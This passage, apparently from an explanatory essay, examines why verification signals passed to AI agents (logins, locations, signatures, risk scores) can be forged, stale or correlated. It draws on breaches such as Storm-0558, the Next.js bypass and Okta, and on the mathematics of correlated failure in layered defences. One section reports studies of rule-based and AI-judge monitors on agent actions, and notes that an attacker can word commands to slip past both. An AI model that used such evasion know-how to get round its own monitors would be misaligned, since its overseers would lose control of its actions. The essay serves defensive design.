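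The key was still active because Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021, after the process had contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic warning about old keys. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it corrected this and said it had found no crash dump containing the key. The Review Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group got the key.

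Storm-0558 was an unusually capable group, so the case is poor evidence of how often signed records are forged. It does show that a signature protects the recipient only if the key is still secret and the recipient checks what that key is allowed to sign. The company that issued the key could not vouch for its secrecy, and a downstream agent has even less information about it.

A record is much easier to forge when it has no signature. Next.js, Vercel's popular framework for building websites, has *middleware*, which is code that runs before the code for the requested page. Many developers used it to check whether a visitor had permission to see that page. Vercel's *Authorization Bypass in Next.js Middleware* (2025) disclosed a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-29927, that let visitors get around such checks.

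Next.js sometimes sends requests to itself, and it marked these so that its middleware would not run on them twice. According to trackr.live's *The Next.js Middleware Bypass Is a Lesson* (2026), an outside request could carry the same mark, and the framework would then treat the check as already done.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA rated the technical impact as "total" and judged that attackers could automate an attack, but it had recorded no exploitation as of 8 April 2025. So we can learn about a weak design from this case, but very little about actual losses.

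The flaw had also looked less serious at first. According to Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), the company gave the first report, on 27 February, a lower priority because it concerned only old versions. A second email two days later reported that recent versions were also affected, and Vercel published its advisory on 21 March.

Like the Next.js mark, an unsigned "already verified" field in an agent's input can be trusted only if nobody outside the system can write to it. The agent can't check this by reading the field.

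### A stale answer

Okta runs login systems for other companies, whose staff sometimes upload diagnostic files when they ask Okta for help. In 2023, attackers broke into Okta's support system and found session tokens in some of those files. They used the tokens to take over sessions that customers had already opened (Alnour, Nuseibeh et al., *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense*, 2026).

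The login checks had correctly identified the users, and the tokens were genuine. The tokens later changed hands, but the systems that received them still treated whoever presented a token as the person who had logged in.

Storm-0558 had earlier used a stolen token against Microsoft itself. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers access to the corporate network. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. In 2021 the group captured a token from the engineer's account and reused it to enter the network as that employee. The login and the token were both real, even though the device was compromised.

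Making tokens expire sooner helps in some cases. A token that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a week-old support file. But shorter lifetimes don't stop a thief who acts at once or can keep collecting new tokens, so a recent login could be as compromised as an old one. Dutch police say that Genesis Market gathered its data in real time and notified buyers when a victim changed a password. The security firm SpyCloud, quoted by Krebs on Security, likewise said that buyers had current data for as long as the victim's computer stayed infected.

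Age therefore matters only as a rough guide to whether anything relevant has changed since T, such as who holds the device, which network it is on, or whether the owner has reported a theft. A service may have some of this information and never pass it to the agent.

An agent's own record of a check can also become stale. Suppose a customer passes a check at the start of a chat and the agent notes "verified" in its memory. The customer then walks away from the shared computer, and two hours later someone types a new request into the same window. The note is still accurate about the earlier check, but if the agent relies on it for the new request, it assumes that the same person is still at the keyboard.

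### An answer to a different question

A familiar location doesn't prove ownership, as the example of the Instagram owner's neighbour showed. Members of the owner's household match the owner even more closely, because they share the owner's IP address and, if they use the same laptop, its browser details and perhaps its cookies. A teenager who wants to get into a parent's account, or a husband going through a bitter divorce, passes the location and device checks without faking anything.

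Stronger checks can have the same gap. Alnour and colleagues recount the 2022 breach of Uber, in which an attacker had a contractor's stolen password but still needed the contractor to approve the login. The attacker kept triggering approval requests until the contractor accepted one. The check could establish that the contractor had pressed "approve", but the system treated this as proof that the contractor was logging in. The code in the Instagram breach had a similar fault because it tested control of an address the requester had supplied.

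Sometimes the check correctly identifies the person, but the agent wrongly assumes that anyone who has logged in is allowed to do what they request. Security engineers distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who someone is, from *authorisation*, which establishes what they may do. An employee who has logged in correctly may have no right to see the payroll. At Uber, the attacker moved from the contractor's account to other employees' accounts and eventually gained elevated permissions on internal tools. Alnour and colleagues argue that the damage at Uber and Okta depended less on the strength of the login than on what the compromised account or session could do.

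They propose restricting permissions to match the risk that remains after login. In one of their examples, a doctor logs in from an ambulance with only a smartcard, over unsecured Wi-Fi. Demanding more proof could delay treatment, so the system keeps the patient's profile and test orders available and switches off less urgent functions, such as managing appointments and printing reports.

To find such settings, the method labels each operation "must-have", "nice-to-have" or "optional", and lists the data that operation needs to read or change. Software then searches for the settings that lose the least functionality at each level of risk, and an administrator chooses among them. In six modelled scenarios from hospitals and industrial plants, the method found better trade-offs than a standard policy of giving each role the fewest permissions it needs. In five of the six, it also beat a more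 flexible policy based on attributes. The likelihood of each attack and the sensitivity of each asset are inputs to the model, so these results don't show that real attackers would do less damage.

Any restriction applies equally to the honest user, because the system can't tell a hijacked session from a legitimate one. This is tolerable in the ambulance, where the doctor can do without the appointment calendar. It works badly for account recovery, because the only operation the locked-out customer needs, changing the email address, is also the most dangerous one on the list, so switching off everything else would protect very little.

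An agent that acts on "logged in" or "known location" assumes that the check tested what its own action depends on. Unlike a forged signature or a rented address, a mismatch between the two can be visible to an agent that knows what the check tests.

### Silence taken as a pass

The 2025 Next.js flaw let a request reach the code behind a page without the permission check having run. That code received no forged record, and nothing in the request indicated that the check had been skipped. The developer had written the page assuming that anyone who reached it had permission.

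Datadog Security Labs lists this assumption among the conditions for harm. The application relied on middleware for its security checks and did not validate the request later. Arcjet recommends repeating the check in the code that performs the action, so that this code still rejects an unauthorized request that skips the middleware. Arcjet sells security software for web applications and has a commercial interest in this advice, but its reasoning is sound because the code that performs the action has access to the user's identity and the details of the request.

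If a rule is repeated in two places, the copies can drift apart, and keeping it in one place is a reasonable way to avoid that. According to trackr.live, the framework's own documentation had steered developers towards the middleware. They were less careless than unable to see the single point of failure in a common pattern.

The Storm-0558 intrusion involved the same failure. No code in the mail system compared the type of key with the type of account. The system worked normally for every honest user, and no component reported that the comparison was missing, because a missing check doesn't produce the error message that a failed check usually does.

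The absence of an alarm can be just as uninformative. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of access to its mailboxes. The rule worked only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the log. The same activity would not have triggered this alert for a Microsoft customer without that licence, so the lack of an alert would not have been evidence that the customer's mailboxes were secure.

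Even at the State Department, the activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide this kind of logging by default, at no extra charge.

Likewise, if an agent finds no fraud warning attached to a request, that is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a detector was running, covered this kind of request and had time to finish.

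### What an agent could have observed

No AI agent handled the requests in the cases below, so the last column describes what an agent could have seen if it had replaced the component that accepted them.

| Failure | Example | What the agent could have observed |
|---|---|---|
| An input the attacker chose | A rented home address in the victim's city, or a device profile from Genesis Market | Nothing in the passing result. Possibly a reply time too long for the stated location, if the service measured it and passed it on |
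| A forged record, with a genuine key | Storm-0558's tokens | A consumer key had signed a token for an organisation's mailbox |
| A forged record, with no signature | The Next.js flaw | No user with the right permission, if the agent looked this up itself |
| A stale answer | Session tokens from Okta's support files | The age of the login and any change of device or network since, if the service passed these on. The token itself looked valid |
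| An answer to a different question | A household member on the owner's laptop, or the approval request at Uber | The check tested a place, a device or the press of a button, while the action required ownership or permission |
| Silence taken as a pass | The missing key comparison at Microsoft, or mailboxes without an access log | No record of the check, if the agent knew which records to expect |

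## Why several checks can miss the same attacker

A service that can't fully trust one check will usually add another, and the usual argument is that their miss rates multiply. Information Security Buzz's *How well does defense in depth really work* gives an example with two layers that each miss 10% of attacks. Together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third, equally good layer would reduce that to 0.1%.

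This calculation assumes that the layers' misses are *independent*, meaning that if one layer misses an attack, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. But the second layer's 10% miss rate covers all attacks, including easy ones that the first layer already stops. Its miss rate on the remaining attacks could be much higher.

Fraud checks may be especially prone to missing the same attacker because they share inputs. A thief who rents a home internet connection in the account owner's city is more likely to get past both the location check and the risk score.

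Tests of security products found the same problem. Frei (2013), writing for the testing company NSS Labs, reported that significantly more exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) got past several layers than models that ignore correlation would predict. According to SecurityWeek's *Layered Security Approach Still Fails to Block Exploits*, NSS Labs tested 37 products against 1,711 exploits, and only 3% of the product combinations caught them all. That 3% is weaker evidence about independence than Frei's comparison with a prediction, because even independent layers with a joint miss rate of 1% would let about 17 of the 1,711 exploits through.

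Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, describe the pessimistic case, where every product detects the same easy attacks and the organisation remains vulnerable to the rest. They recommend measuring how many attacks a product catches that the existing layers miss. Two firewalls with the same detection rate can differ greatly on this measure.

### The covariance equation

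In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini show what the multiplication argument leaves out. They apply a result about backup systems to pairs of intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of a break-in.

Let $x$ be one specific attack and $P(x)$ the probability that the next attack is $x$. Layer A misses $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)$, and layer B misses it with probability $\theta_B(x)$. A's overall miss rate, $Q_A$, is the average of $\theta_A(x)$ over all attacks, weighted by $P(x)$. $Q_B$ is the same average for B.

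Now suppose that for any one specific attack the two layers fail independently. Both then miss $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. Nobody knows which attack will come next, so we average over all of them:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

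where

$$\mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sum_x P(x)\,\big(\theta_A(x) - Q_A\big)\big(\theta_B(x) - Q_B\big)$$

The multiplication argument includes $Q_A Q_B$ but omits the covariance. The covariance is positive when attacks that are unusually hard for A to catch also tend to be harder than usual for B, and negative when they tend to be easier than usual for B.

Two layers can fail independently on each specific attack and still fail together more often across all attacks than independence would predict. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) explain why in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. If one layer fails on a randomly chosen case, that case was probably difficult, so the other layer is more likely to fail on it too.

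If every attack is as hard for one layer as for the other, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are identical and their covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Two layers with the same blind spots therefore both miss an attack at least as often as the product of their separate miss rates, and exactly that often only if all attacks are equally hard.

The derivation assumes that the layers miss each specific attack independently, so the description of $x$ has to include everything that affects both layers. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of heavy network traffic. For fraud checks, the description would include the IP address if both layers read it. The equation also treats each layer's miss rate as fixed, although people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too.

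#### The cost of being unsure

Littlewood and Povyakalo describe independence as one point on a spectrum from layers that never fail together to layers that always do. A designer who multiplies the layers' failure probabilities to estimate the chance that they all fail is claiming that joint failure is no more likely than it would be under independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo ask how much a little doubt about that claim should raise the estimate.

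If two backup systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But an assessor who is only 90% sure that they fail together no more often than that must allow for a 10% chance that whenever one fails, the other does too. The assessor can then safely claim only about one joint failure in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times worse.

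Testing can partly make up for this. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000. This works for a reactor because the test team knows when the system should have responded, but it works less well for fraud because a missed attack looks like an honest request, at least until the owner complains. A month without known losses is therefore weaker evidence than 2,000 successful tests.

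### Crude and skilled attackers

Suppose that 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilled. Crude attackers try a stolen password from their own computer, while skilled ones first match the owner's city and device. Two layers of checks each miss 1% of crude attacks and 80% of skilled ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The signals in the Telenor study missed 1% of the simplest simulated attacks and 22% of the real takeovers, with honest users prompted at the same rate in both cases.

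Each layer's overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.089$$

or 8.9%, which sounds respectable. Multiplication predicts that two such layers will miss $0.089^2$, or about 0.8%. The following table shows what happens to 10,000 attacks, if the layers fail independently within each group.

| | Crude | Skilled | Total | Share skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that arrive | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
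| Attacks that pass the first layer | 90 | 800 | 890 | 90% |
| Attacks that pass both layers | about 1 | 640 | 641 | over 99% |

The true joint miss rate is 6.4%, eight times the prediction. The covariance equation gives the same answer:

$$\mathrm{cov} = 0.9 \times (0.01 - 0.089)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.80 - 0.089)^2 \approx 0.056$$

Adding this to the 0.008 from multiplication gives 0.064. About seven-eighths of the joint misses therefore come from the term that multiplication leaves out.

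The first layer changes the mix of attacks. Skilled attacks are 10% of what it receives and about 90% of what it lets through. The second layer still misses 1% of crude attacks and 80% of skilled ones, but because most of the attacks that reach it are skilled, it misses 72% of them. A vendor could accurately advertise that the second layer catches 91% of attacks in the original mix, but it catches only 28% of those that get past the first layer.

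A third identical layer would miss 512 of the 641 that reached it, or 80%. If the layers' errors were independent, only about 7 of the original 10,000 would get past all three.

The first check stops most attacks, but the second stops only 28% of those that remain, so an AI agent behind these layers would be wrong to count two passes as two separate pieces of evidence. Attacks are rarer among the requests that reach the agent than among those that first arrive, but nearly all the remaining attacks come from people who know how to look like the owner. Calculating how much a pass should change the agent's belief in any single request also requires the rate at which honest customers pass.

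The example also assumes that attackers' habits stay the same. If matching the owner's city becomes easy and half of all attacks are skilled, each layer misses 40.5% of attacks and both together miss 32%, even though neither layer has changed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that deliberate attacks differ from random faults in this way, since intruders may exploit a newly found hole intensively until someone fixes it. They still defend using probability, because the system's owner is uncertain about what attackers will do next. Any report of a measured joint miss rate should therefore include the date of the measurement.

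### What the last layer should be good at

The last layer should be strongest against the attacks that earlier layers are most likely to miss. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity". They distinguish it from keeping layers separate or building them differently in the hope that their weaknesses will differ.

Suppose we replace the second layer with one that misses 30% of crude attacks but only 20% of skilled ones. On its own, the new layer performs much worse, missing 29% of all attacks compared with 8.9% for the old one. But of the 890 attacks that pass the first layer, it misses only 187 (27 crude and 160 skilled), which is 71% fewer than the old layer missed. The combined miss rate is 1.9%, lower than the 2.6% we would get by multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates, because the covariance is now negative.

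Someone choosing layers by their individual scores would have rejected the better one. To avoid this, Littlewood and Strigini rewrite their equation by type of attack. If $C_i$ is a type, and $Q_{A|i}$ is layer A's miss rate on that type, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_i P(C_i)\,\big(Q_{A|i}\,Q_{B|i} + \mathrm{cov}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the covariance within one type. It is zero if at least one layer is equally likely to miss every attack of that type, as assumed in the crude-and-skilled example. In practice, "skilled" attackers would have very different resources, so some covariance would remain within that group and the true figure could be worse than 6.4%.

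A designer who doesn't trust that assumption can use a cruder bound. Two layers together can't miss more of any type than the better layer misses alone, so adding up the better layer's misses for each type gives a ceiling on what the pair misses. This ceiling holds even if the layers' failures overlap as much as possible within each type. It is 8.9% for the two original layers, so the second layer guarantees no improvement, and 2.9% for the tailored pair.

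Nobody can know $\theta_A(x)$ for every possible attack, and even rough figures by type of attack are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2004 that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages. A fraud team can at least test the type it fears most, for example by having its own staff attempt account recovery from matching connections.

In the Instagram breach, two-factor authentication was strong where the other layers were weak. Another location check from a different vendor would have helped much less, however accurate it was on ordinary attacks.

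### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. If the versions failed independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly.

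Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students didn't discuss the work with each other, and they produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

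Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with more than one failure.

The shared failures occurred across both universities, so copying within one university wasn't the cause. Some parts of the problem were hard. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The programmers gave "surprisingly similar" answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been most difficult.

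Knight and Leveson tested one small program and cautiously concluded that voting may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their inputs were also random, whereas a fraudster looks for cases that fool several programs at once, so a test with attackers might well have found more overlapping failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the AI model or the programming language did not remove the overlap. Many of the programs made the same mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

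Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures among single programs. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when AI-written programs don't fail independently. Across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models, voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models therefore recovers some of the benefit, but far from all of it.

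### AI judges and fixed rules

The closest recent test to an agent's situation is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which measured whether different checks on an agent's own actions miss the same dangerous ones. Some businesses run these checks before an AI agent executes a command, using a fixed set of rules or another language model to judge whether the command is safe.

The test set contained 560 actions that should be blocked. Yang's rule layer compared each one with 174 text patterns and used no AI. The judges were language models that read each action and chose to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. In the figures below, an action sent for review counts as caught.

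| Layers | Missed individually | Missed together, predicted | Missed together, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges missed the same 29 actions, while multiplying their individual miss rates would give an expected overlap of about 6. The rules were less accurate than either judge, but combining the rules with one judge left only 7 misses.

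Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. Pairs of AI judges scored between about 1.2 and 1.6, while the rules with one judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1, whether or not Yang counted reviews as catches. By the same formula, the two identical layers in the crude-and-skilled example are worth about 1.1.

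Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, overlapped with the American models about as much as models from a single company overlapped with each other.

Improving one layer can also fail to improve the combined system. Yang added extra rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, counting reviews as misses. But combined with any three of the judges, the improved rules caught no additional actions, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules detected. Similarly, a fraud team could buy a better location database and find that its new detections are all crude attacks that the device check already stops.

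#### How far to trust Yang's result

No attacker adapted to the layers during the study. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and may also be able to word it so that the judge approves. A low joint miss rate on a fixed set of actions is therefore weak evidence that the layers would stop such an attacker.

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges were independent either. The study found no clear correlation between them, but all four pairings of the rules with a judge failed a planned test for near-independence. On another team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, a rules-and-judge pair was only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

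The rules also worked much better on familiar material. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in both the set used to tune them and the set used to patch them, but 52.9% in a third set covering areas for which nobody had written rules. Even if its errors are independent of the other layer's, a layer that misses half of all attacks still lets through about half of those the other layer misses.

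The reason the judges overlapped is also unclear. Some actions may have been hard for any judge, or language models may share a particular weakness. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted reviews. The overlap matters more than its cause to a business deciding whether to add another judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a similar problem in defences against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, they report that the layers were not independent and that combining separate measurements of them understated what got through.

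None of these experiments tested fraud checks on customers, but they suggest looking at whether the checks rely on the same evidence. For example, an agent may read the same location and device fields as the risk score. If the attacker chose the values in those fields, a more capable model will reason better but mostly reach the same wrong answer. Checking the requested email address against the account's records uses different evidence.

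### When more layers still help

It would be wrong to conclude that extra layers are pointless. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a future in which AI lets attackers make huge numbers of creative attempts, each different from the others. If each of $n$ defences fails with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attacks gets through all of them is

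$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

When the risk is small, this is close to $N p^n$. The risk therefore grows in proportion to the number of attacks, while each new defence multiplies it by $p$. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a breach. With twenty such defences, the same risk would take about 21,000 attacks.

This is a strong argument for layers, but $p^n$ is the multiplication argument again. Lohn's formula requires the defences, as well as the attacks, to be independent of each other. Lohn treats a single average $p$ as cautious, which is correct when some defences are stronger than others. But if some attackers are much better than others at beating every layer, the average makes the defences look stronger than they are.

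Suppose the service in the crude-and-skilled example wants no more than 1 attack in 1,000 to get through. It needs 21 layers, although multiplying the average miss rate of 8.9% across layers suggests that three are enough. Almost every attack that survives is skilled, so each new layer removes only about 20% of what is left. The joint miss rate still falls exponentially as layers are added, but at the rate set by the skilled attackers. Adding one layer that stops most skilled attackers would cost far less than adding 18 more that miss most of them.

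Lohn also considers attackers who learn. If a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the attacker can work through the layers one at a time, and the expected number of failed attempts along the way is

$$N = \frac{n(1-p)}{p}$$

Two defences that each fail 2% of the time hold out for 98 attempts on average, compared with 2,500 under the independent model. In this case, doubling the number of layers only doubles the attacker's work, so layers help mainly by giving the defender more chances to notice failed attempts. In Lohn's example, 15 defences each take about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through all 15 is then below 5%.

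That calculation leaves out information sharing, because attackers would presumably worry that defenders were listening. But the Instagram hackers shared their method openly, so people who copied it didn't have to make the failed attempts that might have given them away.

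## How far to discount a signal that can be faked

An AI agent should think an attack less likely when a recovery request comes from the owner's usual city. How much less likely depends on how often owners' requests come from that city and how often attackers' requests appear to. Faking the location raises the attackers' rate, so the more attackers who can fake it, the more the agent should discount the signal.

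### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The calculation is simplest with *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If one recovery request in 100 is an attack, the odds of attack are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, then takes a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{owner}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{owner})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{owner})}$$

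The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. The evidence makes an attack less likely if the ratio is below 1, more likely if it is above 1, and no more or less likely if it is exactly 1.

*Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) bases a test for suspicious LinkedIn logins on this ratio. The test, like the risk-score formula tested at Telenor, assumes that attackers don't tailor their location and browser to each victim, so it needs a correction for those who do.

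Let $s$ be the share of attackers who can fake a match, and assume for now that all of them do. Suppose the location matches for 95% of owners (the rest are travelling) and for 5% of the attackers who don't fake it, who happen to be in the right area. Then

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{s + 0.05(1-s)}{0.95} \approx 0.053 + s$$

Out of 10,000 recovery requests, 9,900 come from owners and 100 from attackers. The table shows who is left after a match.

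| Attackers who can fake a match ($s$) | Owners who match | Attackers who match | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,405 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Half | 9,405 | 52.5 | 0.55 | 0.56% |
| All | 9,405 | 100 | 1.05 | 1.05% |

If no attacker can fake the location, a match cuts the chance of attack from 1% to about 0.05%. If half of attackers can, the chance stays above 0.5%, roughly ten times what an agent would estimate if it assumed nobody could fake the location. If all of them can, a match very slightly raises the chance of attack, because attackers always match while some owners are away from home.

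The first few attackers who learn to fake a match weaken the signal most, relative to their number. When $s$ rises from 0 to 5%, the number of attackers who match nearly doubles, from 5 to about 10.

### When an extra check is worth its cost

Whether a 0.56% chance of attack is low enough to proceed depends on what the agent is about to do. Suppose an account takeover costs $300, and an extra check costs $1 and stops every attack. The check pays for itself when the chance of attack is above 1 in 300, or 0.33%. In the example, the chance reaches that level when about 28% of attackers can fake the match.

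To find this point for any loss $L$, note that a $1 check breaks even when the odds of attack are 1 to $L-1$. The odds before the match were 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio has to be $99/(L-1)$, which gives

$$s^* \approx \frac{99}{L-1} - 0.053$$

| Loss from a takeover | Chance of attack at which the check pays | Share of attackers who must be able to fake a match |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 95% |
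| $200 | 0.5% | 44% |
| $300 | 0.33% | 28% |
| $500 | 0.2% | 15% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

When more than about $1,880 is at stake, the check is worth running after a match even if nobody can fake one, because a few attackers match by luck. Below about $95, it is never worth running after a match, even if every attacker can fake one. The same match can therefore be strong enough to allow a change to a notification setting but far too weak to allow a change to the account's email address.

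The cost of a check includes lost customers as well as the price of sending a code. If a $1 check drives away one owner in 100, and each lost customer costs the service $100, the total cost is $2 and the break-even share rises from 28% to 61%. The break-even share also rises to 61% if the check costs $1 in total but stops only half of the attacks. As with any later layer, the relevant stopping rate is the rate for attackers who got past the earlier checks.

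### Why a mismatch can remain useful

A mismatch occurs for 5% of owners and for 95% of the attackers who can't fake the location, so its likelihood ratio is $0.95(1-s)/0.05$, or $19(1-s)$.

If half of attackers can fake a location match, a match lowers the chance of attack only from 1% to 0.56%, but a mismatch raises it to 8.8%. If 80% can, a match lowers it only to 0.85%, while a mismatch still raises it to 3.7%. Mismatches remain informative because they are rare among owners, so even a few attackers who can't fake the location noticeably raise the attack rate in that group.

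When $s$ reaches about 95%, attackers match as often as owners and so also fail to match as often, which makes both results worthless. Below that point, an agent has reason to keep acting on mismatches after it has stopped giving much weight to matches. Even at 8.8%, though, more than nine mismatches in ten come from honest people, so a mismatch justifies asking for more proof but not locking the account.

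Freeman and colleagues measured a real signal of this kind, which was whether a login came from a country in the user's history. The attacks in their data date from the first half of 2015. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their percentages.

| Type of login | Country matched | Ratio for a match | Ratio for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 96.3% | | |
| One attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | 1.0% | 0.01 | 27 |
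| Accounts later found to be compromised | 93.3% | 0.97 | 1.8 |

A matching country was very strong evidence of honesty against the botnet but almost worthless among the compromised accounts, although a mismatch there still nearly doubled the odds of attack. LinkedIn's defences, which used country history, had blocked nearly all of the botnet's attempts but had failed to stop the attacks on the compromised accounts. The compromised accounts are therefore the better guide for an agent behind similar defences.

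### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the agent receives two fields, "location: familiar" and "risk: low". If the risk score already includes the location, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each field counts the location twice.

In an extreme case, the score is low exactly when the location matches, so it adds no information. If half of attackers can fake a match, the correct chance of attack after a match is 0.56%, and the $1 check is worthwhile. An agent that counts both fields applies the ratio of 0.55 twice and gets 0.31%, so it skips the check because the result is below the 0.33% threshold. Double counting also harms honest travellers whose location doesn't match, because it raises their estimated chance of attack from the correct 8.8% to 48%.

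The correct second factor is the ratio for the location *given the score*:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{low score, attack})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{low score, owner})}$$

In the extreme case, everyone with a low score has a matching location, so this ratio equals 1 and the location adds no evidence. A real score also uses other signals, so the ratio would usually be between 1 and the location's ordinary ratio. An agent that doesn't know what went into the score can't calculate the ratio, so it is safer to use the score alone, as one piece of evidence.

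The starting odds can also lead to double counting. If the service found that 1% of requests *reaching the agent* are attacks, and only requests with a matching location reach it, then the 1% already reflects the match. Applying the location's ratio would count the match twice and make the agent too confident that the request is legitimate, even though it used each field only once.

A service with enough confirmed attacks can estimate from its data how much weight each signal deserves. Freeman and colleagues first multiplied the ratios for IP address and browser as if they were independent, although they knew, for example, that mobile browsers are more common on phone networks. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this caught 75% of attacks. Fitting a separate weight to each term in the formula raised that to 89%. Not all of the gain came from removing overlap between signals, since fitted weights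 also correct for differences in the signals' reliability.

### Signals lose value when decisions depend on them

So far $s$ has been a fixed number, but attackers choose whether to fake a signal. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this choice as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The spammer alters a message whenever getting it past the filter is worth more than the alterations cost.

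They point out that the spammer's changes affect only one of the probabilities in the filter's calculation, namely how often a malicious message has particular features. Honest messages stay the same, and so does the share of spam. Applied to the location example, this gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{match}\mid\text{attack}) = P(\text{match}\mid\text{attack}) + s\,P(\text{mismatch}\mid\text{attack})$$

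or $0.05 + 0.95s$, the same figure as before. The discount is therefore a correction to the attackers' side of the likelihood ratio.

In one experiment, an ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When spammers could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter that took the spammers' best response into account missed 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 honest messages.

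A service should expect a smaller recovery from a location check. The improved filter was given information on how hard each change was for the spammer, and it could check for messages that resembled disguised spam. A location check gives only a yes or no, so a faked match looks the same as a real one.

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary people who want a favourable decision. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it starts admitting pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books. The model has two players. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant then changes his data if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. They argue that hiding the rule doesn't reliably solve the problem, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

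#### A location signal that pays for nothing

How much an attacker gains by faking a location match depends on what the service does with matches. If the service ignored location, no attacker would bother to fake it, so a match would be excellent evidence, but the service would not be using it.

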